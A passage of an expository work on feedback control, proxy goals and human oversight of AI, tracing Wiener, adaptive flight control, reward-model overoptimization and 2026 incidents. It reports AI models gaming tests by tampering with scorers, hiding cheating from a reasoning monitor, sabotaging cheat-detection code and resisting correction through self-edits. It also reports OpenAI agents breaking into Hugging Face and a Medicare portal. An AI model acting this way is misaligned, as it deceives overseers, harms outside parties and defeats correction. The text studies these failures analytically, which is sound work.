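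Ashby's answer was that the parts of a brain affect one another only some of the time. A learner driver who changes gear may steer towards the pavement, but in a skilled driver the two actions are independent. If twenty parts could each settle separately and keep their settings, the twenty searches would take about twenty seconds in total. This shortens the search greatly, but only for problems that can be split into parts that are solved separately. Gradient descent instead avoids blind search by following the slope of the loss.

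### The MIT rule

Aircraft designers in the 1950s needed controllers that could adjust themselves, because an elevator that turns a plane sharply in thick air near the ground does much less in thin air. In 1958 H. P. Whitaker and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a scheme with two loops. The inner loop is an ordinary feedback controller. The outer loop compares the aircraft's response with that of an ideal *reference model* and adjusts the inner controller's setting θ by what engineers call the MIT rule:

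θ′ = −k·e·(∂e/∂θ),

where e is the difference between the two responses and k sets the speed of adaptation. This is gradient descent on ½e², carried out while the aircraft is flying.

Annaswamy and Fradkov note that the rule can become unstable, especially if the adjustment lags well behind the error. A simple case shows how. The pilot gives a steady command r, the controller multiplies it by θ, and the aircraft multiplies the result by an unknown number b. The reference model's response is r, so

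e = (bθ − 1)r.

The slope ∂e/∂θ is br. Since b is unknown, the designer uses r for the slope and lets k absorb the rest, which gives

θ′ = −k·e·r = −kbr²(θ − 1/b).

So θ approaches the right value, 1/b, at a rate of kbr². If the aircraft responds T seconds late, θ follows the bather's equation again and is stable only while kbr²T is below 1.57. With k = 0.5, b = 1 and T = 1, a command of r = 1 makes kbr²T equal to 0.5, which is safe. A command of r = 2 raises it to 2, and θ swings more and more widely. The pilot's commands are part of the outer loop's gain, so a test with gentle commands doesn't show that strong ones are safe.

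### The X-15

The best-known trial of early adaptive control took place on the X-15, an American rocket plane. The plane reached altitudes of about 108 kilometres, and the air pressure on its control surfaces ranged from almost nothing to about 1,900 pounds per square foot. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that, to handle this range, the controller raised its gain until the loop neared instability and began to oscillate slightly. If the oscillation exceeded a set size, the controller lowered the gain. This is close to informative feedback, with the loop's own oscillation as the test signal.

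The system flew 65 times, and the aircraft responded almost identically across nearly all aerodynamic flight conditions. The designers had not needed to know its aerodynamics accurately in advance. But NASA found that the pilot's commands and other stray signals could make the controller cut the gain at bad moments. In Wiener's terms, the test signal was no longer representative. At other times the gain exceeded the limit for stability, and the aircraft's motions diverged because of looseness in the mechanism and limits in the electronics.

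On 15 November 1967 the X-15 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, begins its account with an electrical disturbance during the climb, which slightly degraded control. The aircraft's heading then drifted, and at its peak altitude of 81 kilometres it pointed 15 degrees to the right. It kept turning until it was descending with its nose at right angles to its flight path, then entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin at 36 kilometres but was left in an upside-down dive. The adaptive controller then began a steady oscillation that prevented further recovery, and the aircraft broke up at about 20 kilometres.

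Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight and modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off course and spun into a dive, while the controller's gain oscillated. They concluded that the controller could not adapt to so large a change. However, they had assumed the 80 per cent figure, and the simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, although the real one did. The simulation therefore shows only that such a failure could have been enough to cause the crash.

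Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, put more weight on failures of the electrical power and instruments, which affected both the aircraft and the pilot's decisions, and on the design of the interface between pilot and aircraft. They also report abnormal behaviour by the adaptive controller. Decades after the crash, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues still set out to resolve "lingering questions" about how the aircraft's systems had failed, in a review for NASA. The oscillation began after the spin, so it may explain why Adams could not pull out of the dive, but not why the aircraft had turned sideways earlier.

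### Proofs of stability and what they leave out

From the 1960s, engineers replaced the MIT rule with rules they could prove would keep the system stable. For the proof, they used the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov's method of finding an energy-like quantity that can never increase.

Suppose an error x grows by itself at an unknown rate a, and the controller applies a correction of −θx and raises θ whenever there is an error:

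x′ = ax − θx and θ′ = kx².

The energy-like quantity is V = x² + (θ − a − 1)²/k. Its rate of change is

V′ = 2(a − θ)x² + 2(θ − a − 1)x² = −2x².

V therefore falls whenever x is not zero, and the error must shrink to zero. The proof works for any a, so the designer does not need to know how unstable the aircraft is.

But the equations leave out the wind and assume that the control surfaces respond immediately. Suppose a is 0, k is 1, and a steady wind pushes x by one unit a second. The controller then holds x at about 1/θ. Because this error is never zero, θ keeps rising, and θ³ is roughly 3t after t seconds. Now suppose the control surfaces also respond a tenth of a second late. The loop becomes unstable when θ passes 15.7, which takes a little over 21 minutes. During that time, the error shrinks to about 0.06, so the controller seems to be improving. Once the swings grow, they raise x²,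 which pushes θ up even faster. In a neural network at the edge of stability, by contrast, the swings limit themselves.

Engineers use the term *unmodelled dynamics* for behaviour that a system's equations leave out. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, a 1982 paper by Rohrs and colleagues found that neither the MIT rule nor the rules with stability proofs could reliably withstand unmodelled dynamics or outside disturbances of limited size. The proofs were correct but relied on assumptions that real machines did not meet.

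Dydek and colleagues built a modern adaptive controller with a proof that covers lost control effectiveness and the limits of the control surfaces. In their simulation of the X-15 failure, the controller completed the manoeuvre. They claimed that such controllers would have made all of the programme's roughly 200 flights safe. One simulated failure cannot support such a broad claim, especially if faulty instruments misled the pilot.

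### Making adaptation safer

Slower adaptation keeps the outer loop from reacting to the inner loop's swings, as Wiener's first condition suggests. In the MIT rule example, cutting k from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the largest safe command from about 1.8 to 5.6. But slower adaptation doesn't stop a steady drift. In the wind example, cutting k to a tenth of its value only delays the instability to about three and a half hours.

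Adaptive controllers also need varied inputs. Suppose an aircraft's response is b times the stick position plus an unknown push w from the wind. If the stick stays at 1 and the response is 5, then b = 2 with w = 3 and b = 5 with w = 0 both fit. The controller can drift from one pair to the other without any error to correct it, and then respond badly when the pilot moves the stick. If the stick moves to 2 and the response is 7, only the first pair fits. Engineers call sufficiently varied input *persistent excitation*. Wiener had recommended random electrical noise as a test signal for non-linear machines, partly because it comes close to any curve if it runs long enough.

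The third remedy is to limit the adaptation. In the wind example, the designer could stop θ from changing whenever the error is below 0.1. Since the error is about 1/θ, θ would then stop at 10, safely below 15.7. If the wind were twice as strong, however, θ would stop at 20 and the loop would be unstable. A fixed ceiling of 12 on θ would work in either wind, but would fail if the aircraft became so unstable that a exceeded 12. The designer could also make θ leak slowly back towards a standard value, which Annaswamy and Fradkov compare to regularisation in machine learning, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters from growing too large. With each of these limits, the designer has to assume how bad conditions can get instead of assuming a perfect model.

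### Certifying an agent that edits itself

The engineer fixes the outer loop in all these schemes, so only θ changes. An AI agent that can rewrite its own code or learning procedure may change the outer loop too. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that safety tests do not cover such changes. A behavioural test examines an agent's *policy*, the rule it currently uses to choose actions. Its future policy also depends on how it learns and which changes to itself it accepts.

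Suppose two agents give the same answers to every test question today. Each correction from a person removes 5 per cent of the first agent's remaining error on some matter, but only 0.1 per cent of the second's. If the law changes and people correct both agents a hundred times, the first has less than 1 per cent of its error left and the second still has about 90 per cent. Testing today's answers would not reveal this difference. The second agent may have made a series of edits to itself that improved its score on its main task and happened to reduce the effect of human feedback, so it need not be hostile to correction. Wang and colleagues also describe agents that lose the internal concepts a correction relies on, or that reject any edit that would make them easier to correct.

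One proposal is to test whether the agent can still learn from correction, or its *teachability*. An evaluator could give it a fixed set of corrections and measure how far its behaviour changes, including on cases outside the set. The evaluator could also test whether the agent can unlearn a chosen behaviour within a limited number of examples. Each edit would then have to maintain or improve performance and keep the agent correctable. The proposal also includes reserving some of the agent's capacity to learn for corrections alone, even if this may reduce performance.

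The experiment by Wang and colleagues gives this only weak support. They trained one classifier up to a fixed limit and another well past it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent, but the same set of corrections improved the first by 0.50 percentage points and the second by 0.44. The stated uncertainties are several times larger than that difference. Neither classifier could modify itself, so the experiment did not test the central claim. Wang and colleagues present it as a toy illustration and rely mainly on their argument.

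The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it also applies to their own tests. An agent that responds to correction today could lose that ability in its next edit, so a single test of teachability is not enough, and the second gate has to check every edit before it takes effect. Wang and colleagues add that the gate must be out of the agent's reach, for example in a separate approval system or in hardware, because otherwise the agent could edit the gate too. An evaluator could then certify the process of change, much as Lyapunov's method shows that no step can increase V. This certificate would also depend on two assumptions, that the gate is beyond the agent's control and that the corrections used in the test resemble the ones people will later need to make.

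## Machines that pursue the measured goal instead of the intended one

Checking every edit to an agent helps only if the check measures what people care about. The thermostat under the hot lamp has the same weakness, and algebra shows why a better controller doesn't fix it.

### Why more gain does not correct a bad sensor

Suppose it is 0 °C outside and a thermostat is set to r = 20. Ovens in the room would warm it by d = 10 degrees without any heating, and a lamp makes the thermometer read b = 3 degrees too high. If x is the true temperature, the reading is x + b. The heater adds L degrees for every degree of error, where L is the loop gain, so once the room has settled

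x = L(r − x − b) + d.

Collecting the terms in x gives

x = L(r − b)/(1 + L) + d/(1 + L).

| Loop gain L | Left over from the ovens | Lost because of the lamp | True temperature | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (heater off) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 13.5 | 16.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.7 | 16.3 | 19.3 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 2.97 | 16.93 | 19.93 |
| 999 | 0.01 | 2.997 | 16.99 | 19.99 |

At a gain of 99, the loop cuts the ovens' effect from 10 degrees to 0.1, but the lamp lowers the room's temperature by 2.97 degrees. Raising the gain further brings the ovens' effect closer to zero and the lamp's closer to its full 3 degrees. With the heater off, the lamp does no harm, because nothing acts on the false reading.

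The reading is (Lr + d + b)/(1 + L), so d and b affect it identically. Someone who watches only the dial can't tell whether a lamp has added 3 degrees to the reading or an oven has added 3 degrees to the room. The loop cancels both, though it should cancel only the oven's heat. To find the fault, someone has to put a second thermometer elsewhere or notice that the room is cold.

### The purpose put into the machine

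*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) took up a related fault, in which people give a machine the wrong goal. Wiener attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it and so must always remain under their control. His counterexample was Samuel's checkers program, which had learned to beat Samuel. Wiener granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but they may do so only long after the machine has finished its task.

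Wiener argued that when two very different agencies work towards a common purpose but communicate incompletely about it, the results will be unsatisfactory. He also argued that some machines act so fast and so irrevocably that people don't have the information to intervene in time. He concluded that anyone who uses such a machine had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

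The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped the machines on any day of those six months, but he didn't know that he needed to. Wiener compared him to a patient with tabes, whose muscles are sound but who falls because he cannot feel where his legs are.

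Wiener's other case was nuclear war, where he thought it quite likely that learning machines would come to decide when to launch the weapons. Nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change in the meantime. The machines would have to learn from a war game instead. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, a machine might win on points while sacrificing everything its owners cared about, including national survival.

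The conclusion doesn't follow if either premise fails. If an owner can see what the machine is doing and easily stop it, he can tolerate a badly specified purpose, since he will correct it as he goes. He doesn't need to interrupt if he has specified the purpose completely. The danger arises when the purpose is badly specified and the owner can't monitor the machine or easily stop it. But the conclusion also requires certainty, in advance, that a stated purpose is the right one, and Wiener gave no method of obtaining it.

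In *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book he finished in 1963, Wiener explained why it is so hard to make a machine pursue the intended goal. People usually get what they want by comparing each intermediate result with what they expected. Because "the feedback goes through us", as Wiener put it, they can turn back. Someone acting for himself therefore needs only enough foresight for the next stretch, but a designer who builds the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until the end has to foresee every step. Wiener said he would hate to take the first ride in a car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over before it hit a tree.

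The book also returns to the war game. A machine set to win under some conventional scoring will pursue victory even if this means exterminating its own side, unless the programmer has included survival in the definition of victory. Wiener doubted that programmers would do this well, because war games had always lagged behind real wars and no one had experienced a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. The people who predicted the least damage could present themselves as patriots, and generals and missile companies had reasons of their own to believe them.

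Wiener put little faith in "failsafe" devices. He wrote that the technique may be necessary but cannot be sufficient, because it works only against dangers that somebody has already recognised. An engineer who knows that a pump may break down, for example, can design it to empty itself instead of exploding.

Both works compare automation with magic in folk tales, which grants what people ask for and not what they should have asked for. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a couple use a talisman to wish for £200. Their son dies in an accident at his factory, and the company sends them £200. They had not thought to ask that the money come without harm to their son. Another of Wiener's tales fits his argument less well. A fisherman frees a jinni from a jar, but the jinni has sworn to kill his rescuer. The danger there comes from malice, which Wiener's argument does not require, and not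 from a badly worded wish.

### When a measure and a goal come apart

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of people's actual goal, such as the number of bottles in place of the owner's profit. Suppose each bottle costs 4 pence to make and sells for 10, and customers buy 10,000 a month.

| Bottles made in a month | Monthly profit |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | £120 |
| 10,000 | £600 |
| 20,000 | £200 |
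| 25,000 | £0 |
| 40,000 | −£600 |

A proxy is like the thermometer under the lamp. The controller works only from the reading, so making it more powerful does not help it detect the fault, just as a faster bottling line only reaches the bottom of the table sooner.

Unlike the bottle count, the lamp adds a constant error. It is 3 degrees however hard the heater works, so an engineer can measure it on the first day and subtract it. In any month when the factory made fewer than 10,000 bottles, more bottles meant more profit, and an owner with years of such records would see a perfect match between output and profit. The bottle count fails as a proxy for profit only once the machine has pushed output beyond the range that anyone has checked. Economists know a version of this problem as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

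A constant bias in the measurement makes the thermostat hold the wrong temperature, but it does not change what a maximising machine does. If the counter added 3,000 to every total, the machine would still choose the same output, because it only compares totals. Only an error that varies with the machine's choices can lead it to a worse one.

The thermostat also stops heating at a reference temperature, so a small bias does only modest harm, whereas "maximum productivity" has no stopping point. With a target of 9,000 bottles, the factory would have earned £540 a month, slightly less than the maximum possible, and would never have gone bankrupt. But to choose that target, the owner needs to know roughly how many bottles he can sell, which the original instruction left out.

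### Is feedback really purpose?

Wiener warned about machines with purposes, and philosophers soon disputed whether any exist. In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined purpose using only an object's inputs and outputs. They called behaviour purposeful if it is directed toward a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with another object or event, as when a torpedo reaches a ship. A roulette wheel is designed not to behave this way. A gun has no purpose in this sense either, because hitting a target is not part of how it works, even though people use it for their own ends.

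"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that is controlled by its error, which makes teleology the same thing as control by negative feedback. This definition removes an old objection to teleology, that a goal would have to act backwards in time to cause the steps leading to it. A homing torpedo, for example, turns because of the sound reaching it now from its target.

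Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked nearly every part of this account. Some of his points concern loose wording. For instance, if behaviour is any change of an object relative to its surroundings, a lamp post exhibits behaviour when a bus drives past. His argument that nobody can identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly bringing in human purposes is harder to answer. If any state that a process ends in can count as its goal, then a stone that rolls downhill and stops in a ditch had the ditch as its goal.

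The feedback criterion rules out the stone, which does not steer around a log in its way. It works less well for a torpedo that follows a noisy decoy. The navy would call this a failure, since the goal was to sink a ship. Judged by behaviour alone, the torpedo has successfully homed in on the loudest noise, so calling it a miss requires referring to what the navy wanted.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with some irritation that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their paper. They asked what difference it would make to the analysis of a car chasing a man if a mechanism were driving instead of a person, in a passage quoted in *The Things We Do*. It may make no difference to the man being chased or to an engineer trying to predict the car's path, but it doesn't follow that the mechanism has a purpose in the same sense as a human driver.

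The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas stressed that difference in a 1952 critique of cybernetics. If a human pilot steers a torpedo from inside, the purpose of the voyage is the pilot's, and the torpedo is his instrument. Jonas saw no reason why replacing the pilot with a regulator that does the same steering should transfer the purpose to the regulator, or to the torpedo as a whole. An animal acts because it needs something and will die without it, whereas nothing is at stake for the torpedo. He concluded that feedback may be necessary for purpose in living things but is never sufficient.

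Jonas seems right that the 1943 definition leaves out need and concern. His thought experiment doesn't settle whether anything mechanical could have them, because a torpedo is a very simple mechanism.

Most of Wiener's warning still holds even if both critics are right. It applies to the bottle factory as long as the machinery keeps increasing a number that is a poor substitute for what the owner wanted, whether or not the factory wants bottles. On Jonas's view, only the people involved have purposes, and the warning is that a machine can carry out a faulty version of one. If nothing is at stake for the machine, it also has no concern for its owners' survival that might make it stop.

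Wiener also made a weaker comparison, likening intelligent machines to the clever Greek slave of a duller Roman master. He said such a slave must often have dominated the man he was supposed to obey, and argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. But the slave had wishes of his own. If machines have none, they could be very capable without this conflict, and the danger would come only from what people had told them to do.

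Taylor's difficulty has since become more important in practice. An engineer can read a thermostat's goal from its dial, but the developers of a trained neural network have to infer its goal from its behaviour, and several goals may fit the same behaviour. For example, a factory controller that maximises bottle production and one that maximises sales behave identically until the market is full.

### A sensor that learns from people

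Some goals have no obvious measure. Wiener discussed machine translation, where a learning machine would need some criterion of a good translation. He suggested a partial test in which one machine translates a text from English into Danish, a second translates it back, and a reader compares the result with the original. He called passing this test necessary but not sufficient. The machines could pass it without translating anything if both left the text in English.

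Wiener didn't expect linguists to produce an adequate set of formal rules in the foreseeable future. His best hope was a mixed system in which an expert human translator acts as critic and teaches the machine as a schoolteacher teaches pupils. Eventually the machine might learn enough to work without the teacher, apart from an occasional refresher course.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which AI developers use to train chatbots, follows much the same plan. People read pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a second neural network, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

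1/(1 + e^(−(a − b))),

where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means an 88 per cent chance. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

In this loop the language model is the controlled system, the training algorithm is the controller, and the reward model is the sensor. The reward model was itself trained on a limited number of human judgements about answers that earlier models wrote. As in the bottle factory, there is usually no reference value at which the error is zero, because a higher score always counts as better. People also no longer judge the answers at each step. They calibrated the reward model beforehand, and it receives no further human feedback unless they judge new answers and retrain it.

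A rare flaw in such a sensor may do no harm until the optimiser searches hard. Suppose a reward model is accurate except for one answer in a thousand, which is worthless but gets an extremely high score because of its phrasing. If a system writes 10 answers and submits the one with the highest score, it picks a worthless answer about 1 per cent of the time. If it writes 1,000, it does so 63 per cent of the time, and if it writes 5,000, over 99 per cent. The reward model is 99.9 per cent accurate on random answers in all three cases, so a spot check of them would not reveal the difference.

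The human judges can also be a faulty sensor. If they tend to prefer confident answers to correct ones, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward confidence. More comparisons from the same judges improve the prediction but don't remove the bias, just as extra gain doesn't fix the loop with the lamp.

### How far to optimise

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge every answer would have cost far too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the *gold* reward. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the large model's choices, then optimised language models against the proxies while recording both the proxy and gold scores.

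The proxy score went on rising. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell, as profit does in the bottle factory. Gao and colleagues plotted this against a distance d, the square root of the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the original model. When a system simply picks the highest-scoring of n answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score then followed

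R(d) = d(α − βd),

and when they trained the model by reinforcement learning instead, it followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

In both formulas, α and β are constants fitted to the data. Roughly, α describes how much the proxy helps at the start, and β describes how quickly it becomes misleading.

The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, picking the best of 10 answers gains 0.90 points of gold reward and the best of 1,000 gains 1.25, but the best of a million, a thousand times as many answers, gains only 1.02. The second curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is about 37 per cent of the distance at which it returns to zero.

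Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons gave higher peaks in the gold score. Developers often add a penalty on the KL divergence to keep the model close to its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that point, so it worked much like stopping early. Stopping early is useful if one knows where the peak is, but the proxy score does not show where it is, so someone has to consult the better and more expensive judge.

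Using a model in place of human judgement made the experiment possible but also limits it. The curves show how one model's scores diverge from another's, and a person's judgement might diverge from both in some other way. The models were also small by present standards, so the constants are mostly of historical interest. The rise and fall in scores is better supported, because it requires only a proxy that is right about ordinary answers and wrong about some extreme ones.

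### Cheating on tests

Much recent training replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. This removes the uncertainty about what human judges prefer, but passing the tests is still a proxy for being a working program. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model scores highly in a way that defeats the point of the task.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It had asked OpenAI's model o3 to make some code run faster. In one run, o3 wrote code that searched the scoring program's memory for the right answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled the step the scorer needed to time it properly. When METR later asked o3 whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten.

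Those answers complicate Wiener's comparison with literal-minded magic. The couple in the story left something out of their wish, whereas the model could state what the user wanted and had still produced something else. Its later answers don't show that it was using this information during the task, but they suggest that explaining the purpose more fully would not have been enough. Training strengthens whatever the scorer rewards, including behaviour that the model would classify as cheating.

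A natural remedy is to add a second sensor. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They were training a model that wrote out its reasoning before acting, and it had learned to cheat, for example by ending a program before the tests could run. A second model that read this reasoning was good at catching the cheating. The researchers then made the second model's verdict part of the reward. After enough training, the first model still cheated but no longer mentioned it in its reasoning.

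The second thermometer helped because it was outside the control loop. Once the controller also acts on its reading, the optimiser can exploit errors in either sensor. A developer can therefore use a monitor to find out what is going wrong, or train against it, but training against it may make it unreliable for finding problems.

Reward hacking can also affect behaviour beyond the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in unrelated evaluations, and sometimes sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that such exploits were acceptable, it still used them, but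 most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear. Because the researchers had supplied the cheating methods, the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen without such help.

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. Counting a cheated run as a success raises the estimate by crediting the model with work it did not do. Counting it as a failure lowers the estimate, perhaps too far, since the model might have been able to complete the task honestly. Running the same tests more times would not close the gap between these estimates.

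## People as the slow part of the loop

Someone supervising a machine can make up for a badly chosen measure by noticing that the results are wrong and switching the machine off. In his 1960 article on automation, Wiener also considers whether the supervisor would notice in time, pointing out that "human action is a feedback action". Like thermostats, supervisors act on information about what has already happened, so they won't switch the machine off until they have some reason to.

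### A switch is not enough

Wiener thought locomotor ataxia (tabes dorsalis) could be as great a deprivation as paralysis. A paralysed man may know exactly how he is falling but cannot move to save himself. A man with ataxia can move, but he falls too because he cannot feel where his legs are.

Supervisors can fail in either way. A night watchman who sees a fire on his screen but has no telephone is like the paralysed man. If he has a telephone but his screen has frozen on a picture of an empty corridor, he is like the man with ataxia. An off switch that the machine cannot disable would give a supervisor a way to act, but it would not correct faulty information about what the machine is doing.

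Wiener expected information about a learning machine's behaviour to reach people late because such machines develop their own tactics. The designer and the operator then lose track of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions, and reconstructing those steps afterwards doesn't prevent harm. He gave the example of a driver who reacts too late to avoid a wall. At 108 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking.

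Wiener also used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. If the boy had to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might drown before he found it. This problem differs from ataxia because the boy can see the water rising but takes too long to act on what he sees.

### Two controllers at different speeds

Wiener claimed more generally that two controllers on very different time scales work together badly, whichever is faster. His example of a slow partner was science, in which "50 years are as a day in the life of the individual". A scientist sees only a small part of this process and can only partly check whether science still serves the ends he cares about. Wiener concluded that preferring knowledge to ignorance does not justify assuming that the faster people use their new powers, the better.

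A fast controller can have trouble with a slow system, as the caretaker in the boiler room shows. Suppose he still visits every hour, but his readings are a day old. By the earlier formula, he must correct less than about 6.4 per cent of the error at each visit, or the temperature will swing more and more widely. If he came every two days and let each correction take effect first, he could safely remove the whole error in one visit.

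Wiener's warning about slow human control applies only when the fast part of a system can do serious harm before the slow part can respond. Engineers often combine a fast loop with a slow one on purpose. On a ship, a quick inner loop controls the rudder while the compass corrects the course. A householder may change a thermostat's setting twice a year, while its switch acts every few minutes. These arrangements work because the slow controller only sets the reference, and nothing that happens between its decisions needs its attention.

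### Four delays

A supervisor has to detect that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and do it, and the delays from these steps add up.

Suppose a shop's AI system starts granting refunds to people who never bought anything. The morning report reveals this after 10 hours. The staff take 2 hours to establish that the refunds are mistakes, the manager takes an hour to agree to a shutdown, and the shutdown takes 6 minutes. At 40 false refunds an hour, the shop pays 524 over the 13.1 hours. An instant off switch would prevent 4 of these, while a report after 5 hours instead of 10 would prevent 200.

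If news of the free money spreads and the rate of false refunds doubles every 3 hours, it will be about 20 times higher by the shutdown. The earlier equation for a fault that grows by itself gives a rough limit. If a is the growth rate and T the delay, no steady policy of graded correction can work once aT reaches 1. Here a is 0.23 an hour and T is 13.1 hours, so aT is about 3. With that delay, the staff could keep up only with a fault that took more than about 9 hours to double.

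This is an illustration, not a prediction, partly because a shutdown is not a graded correction. A single stop works after any delay if the switch still works, though it doesn't prevent the harm done before it. The equation fits repeated adjustments better. Suppose a manager reviews every week how many of the system's decisions need a person's approval, using figures that are four weeks old. If each review aims to remove half of the excess mistakes, the rules will swing further and further between too lax and too strict, because with that delay each review can aim to remove only about 35 per cent of the excess before the swings start to grow. The same policy would settle if the figures were current.

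To make a real prediction, someone would need a single measure of how far the system has departed from what people want. They would also need to know how fast that departure grows without correction, whether its growth stays proportional to its size, and how strongly supervisors respond. For each stage, they would need the range of delays, since an average can hide a long one, such as a weekend when nobody was watching.

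### The attack on Hugging Face

Two incidents in 2026 provide dates for some of these delays, but not the growth rates. Both involved AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. OpenAI was training or testing these agents without the full safeguards of its public products.

In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they first accessed Hugging Face's internal systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July and last accessed them on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

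At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own machines. Staff began to stop the test runs at 17:37, three minutes after agents in one run had solved their test problem. OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July, when it contacted the company about login credentials its investigators had found. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail, because Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials after their use in the attack.

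Hugging Face had noticed the attack sooner. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI (2026) also acknowledged that Hugging Face had begun containing the damage before the two companies' teams were in contact.

Much of this looks like ataxia. OpenAI could stop the runs, and began to within six hours of the alert, but for the eight days before that it did not know its agents had attacked anyone. Earlier, though, people had received the information and misjudged it. On 27 June the monitoring tool had raised an alert about the same kind of test. The staff on call traced the activity to the test but advised that nobody needed to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, the staff took a compromised service offline, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI conceded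 that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the attack, which came from later runs.

These response times come almost entirely from OpenAI. It commissioned an outside review from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the review covered only 7 to 13 July. It therefore left out the June alert and the final response.

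### The Medicare portal

The other incident happened earlier but took longer to come to light. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during a review begun after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the email about 35 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the fault in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

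| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| First access to OpenAI noticing a problem | 8 days 7 hours | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI noticing to its first response | 5 hours 34 minutes, to begin stopping the runs | At least 29 days, to email the agency |
| First response to a confirmed explanation | Within 3 days | 5 days |

The agent's access to the Medicare portal took place within about an hour, so even the six-hour response in July would have been too slow to stop it. The later delays left the fault unconfirmed for 88 days, during which someone else might have found it. They also left OpenAI without a warning about its agents in the three weeks between this incident and the attack on Hugging Face, although nobody can know whether OpenAI would have used the warning well.

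OpenAI and the Australian government both failed to notice the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the company's delay and said investigators would also examine why the government's systems had missed it.

OpenAI still had incomplete information after waiting to send the email. In the email, the company said it had found no evidence of access to credentials. In its later statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it included credentials among the things the model had retrieved, but still reported no access to individual patient records.

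These cases became public because supervision failed, so they don't show how long supervisors usually take. Detection took longest in both, but other stages also went wrong. The staff on call misjudged an alert in June, and in the Medicare case OpenAI took another month to tell the people who could fix the portal.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

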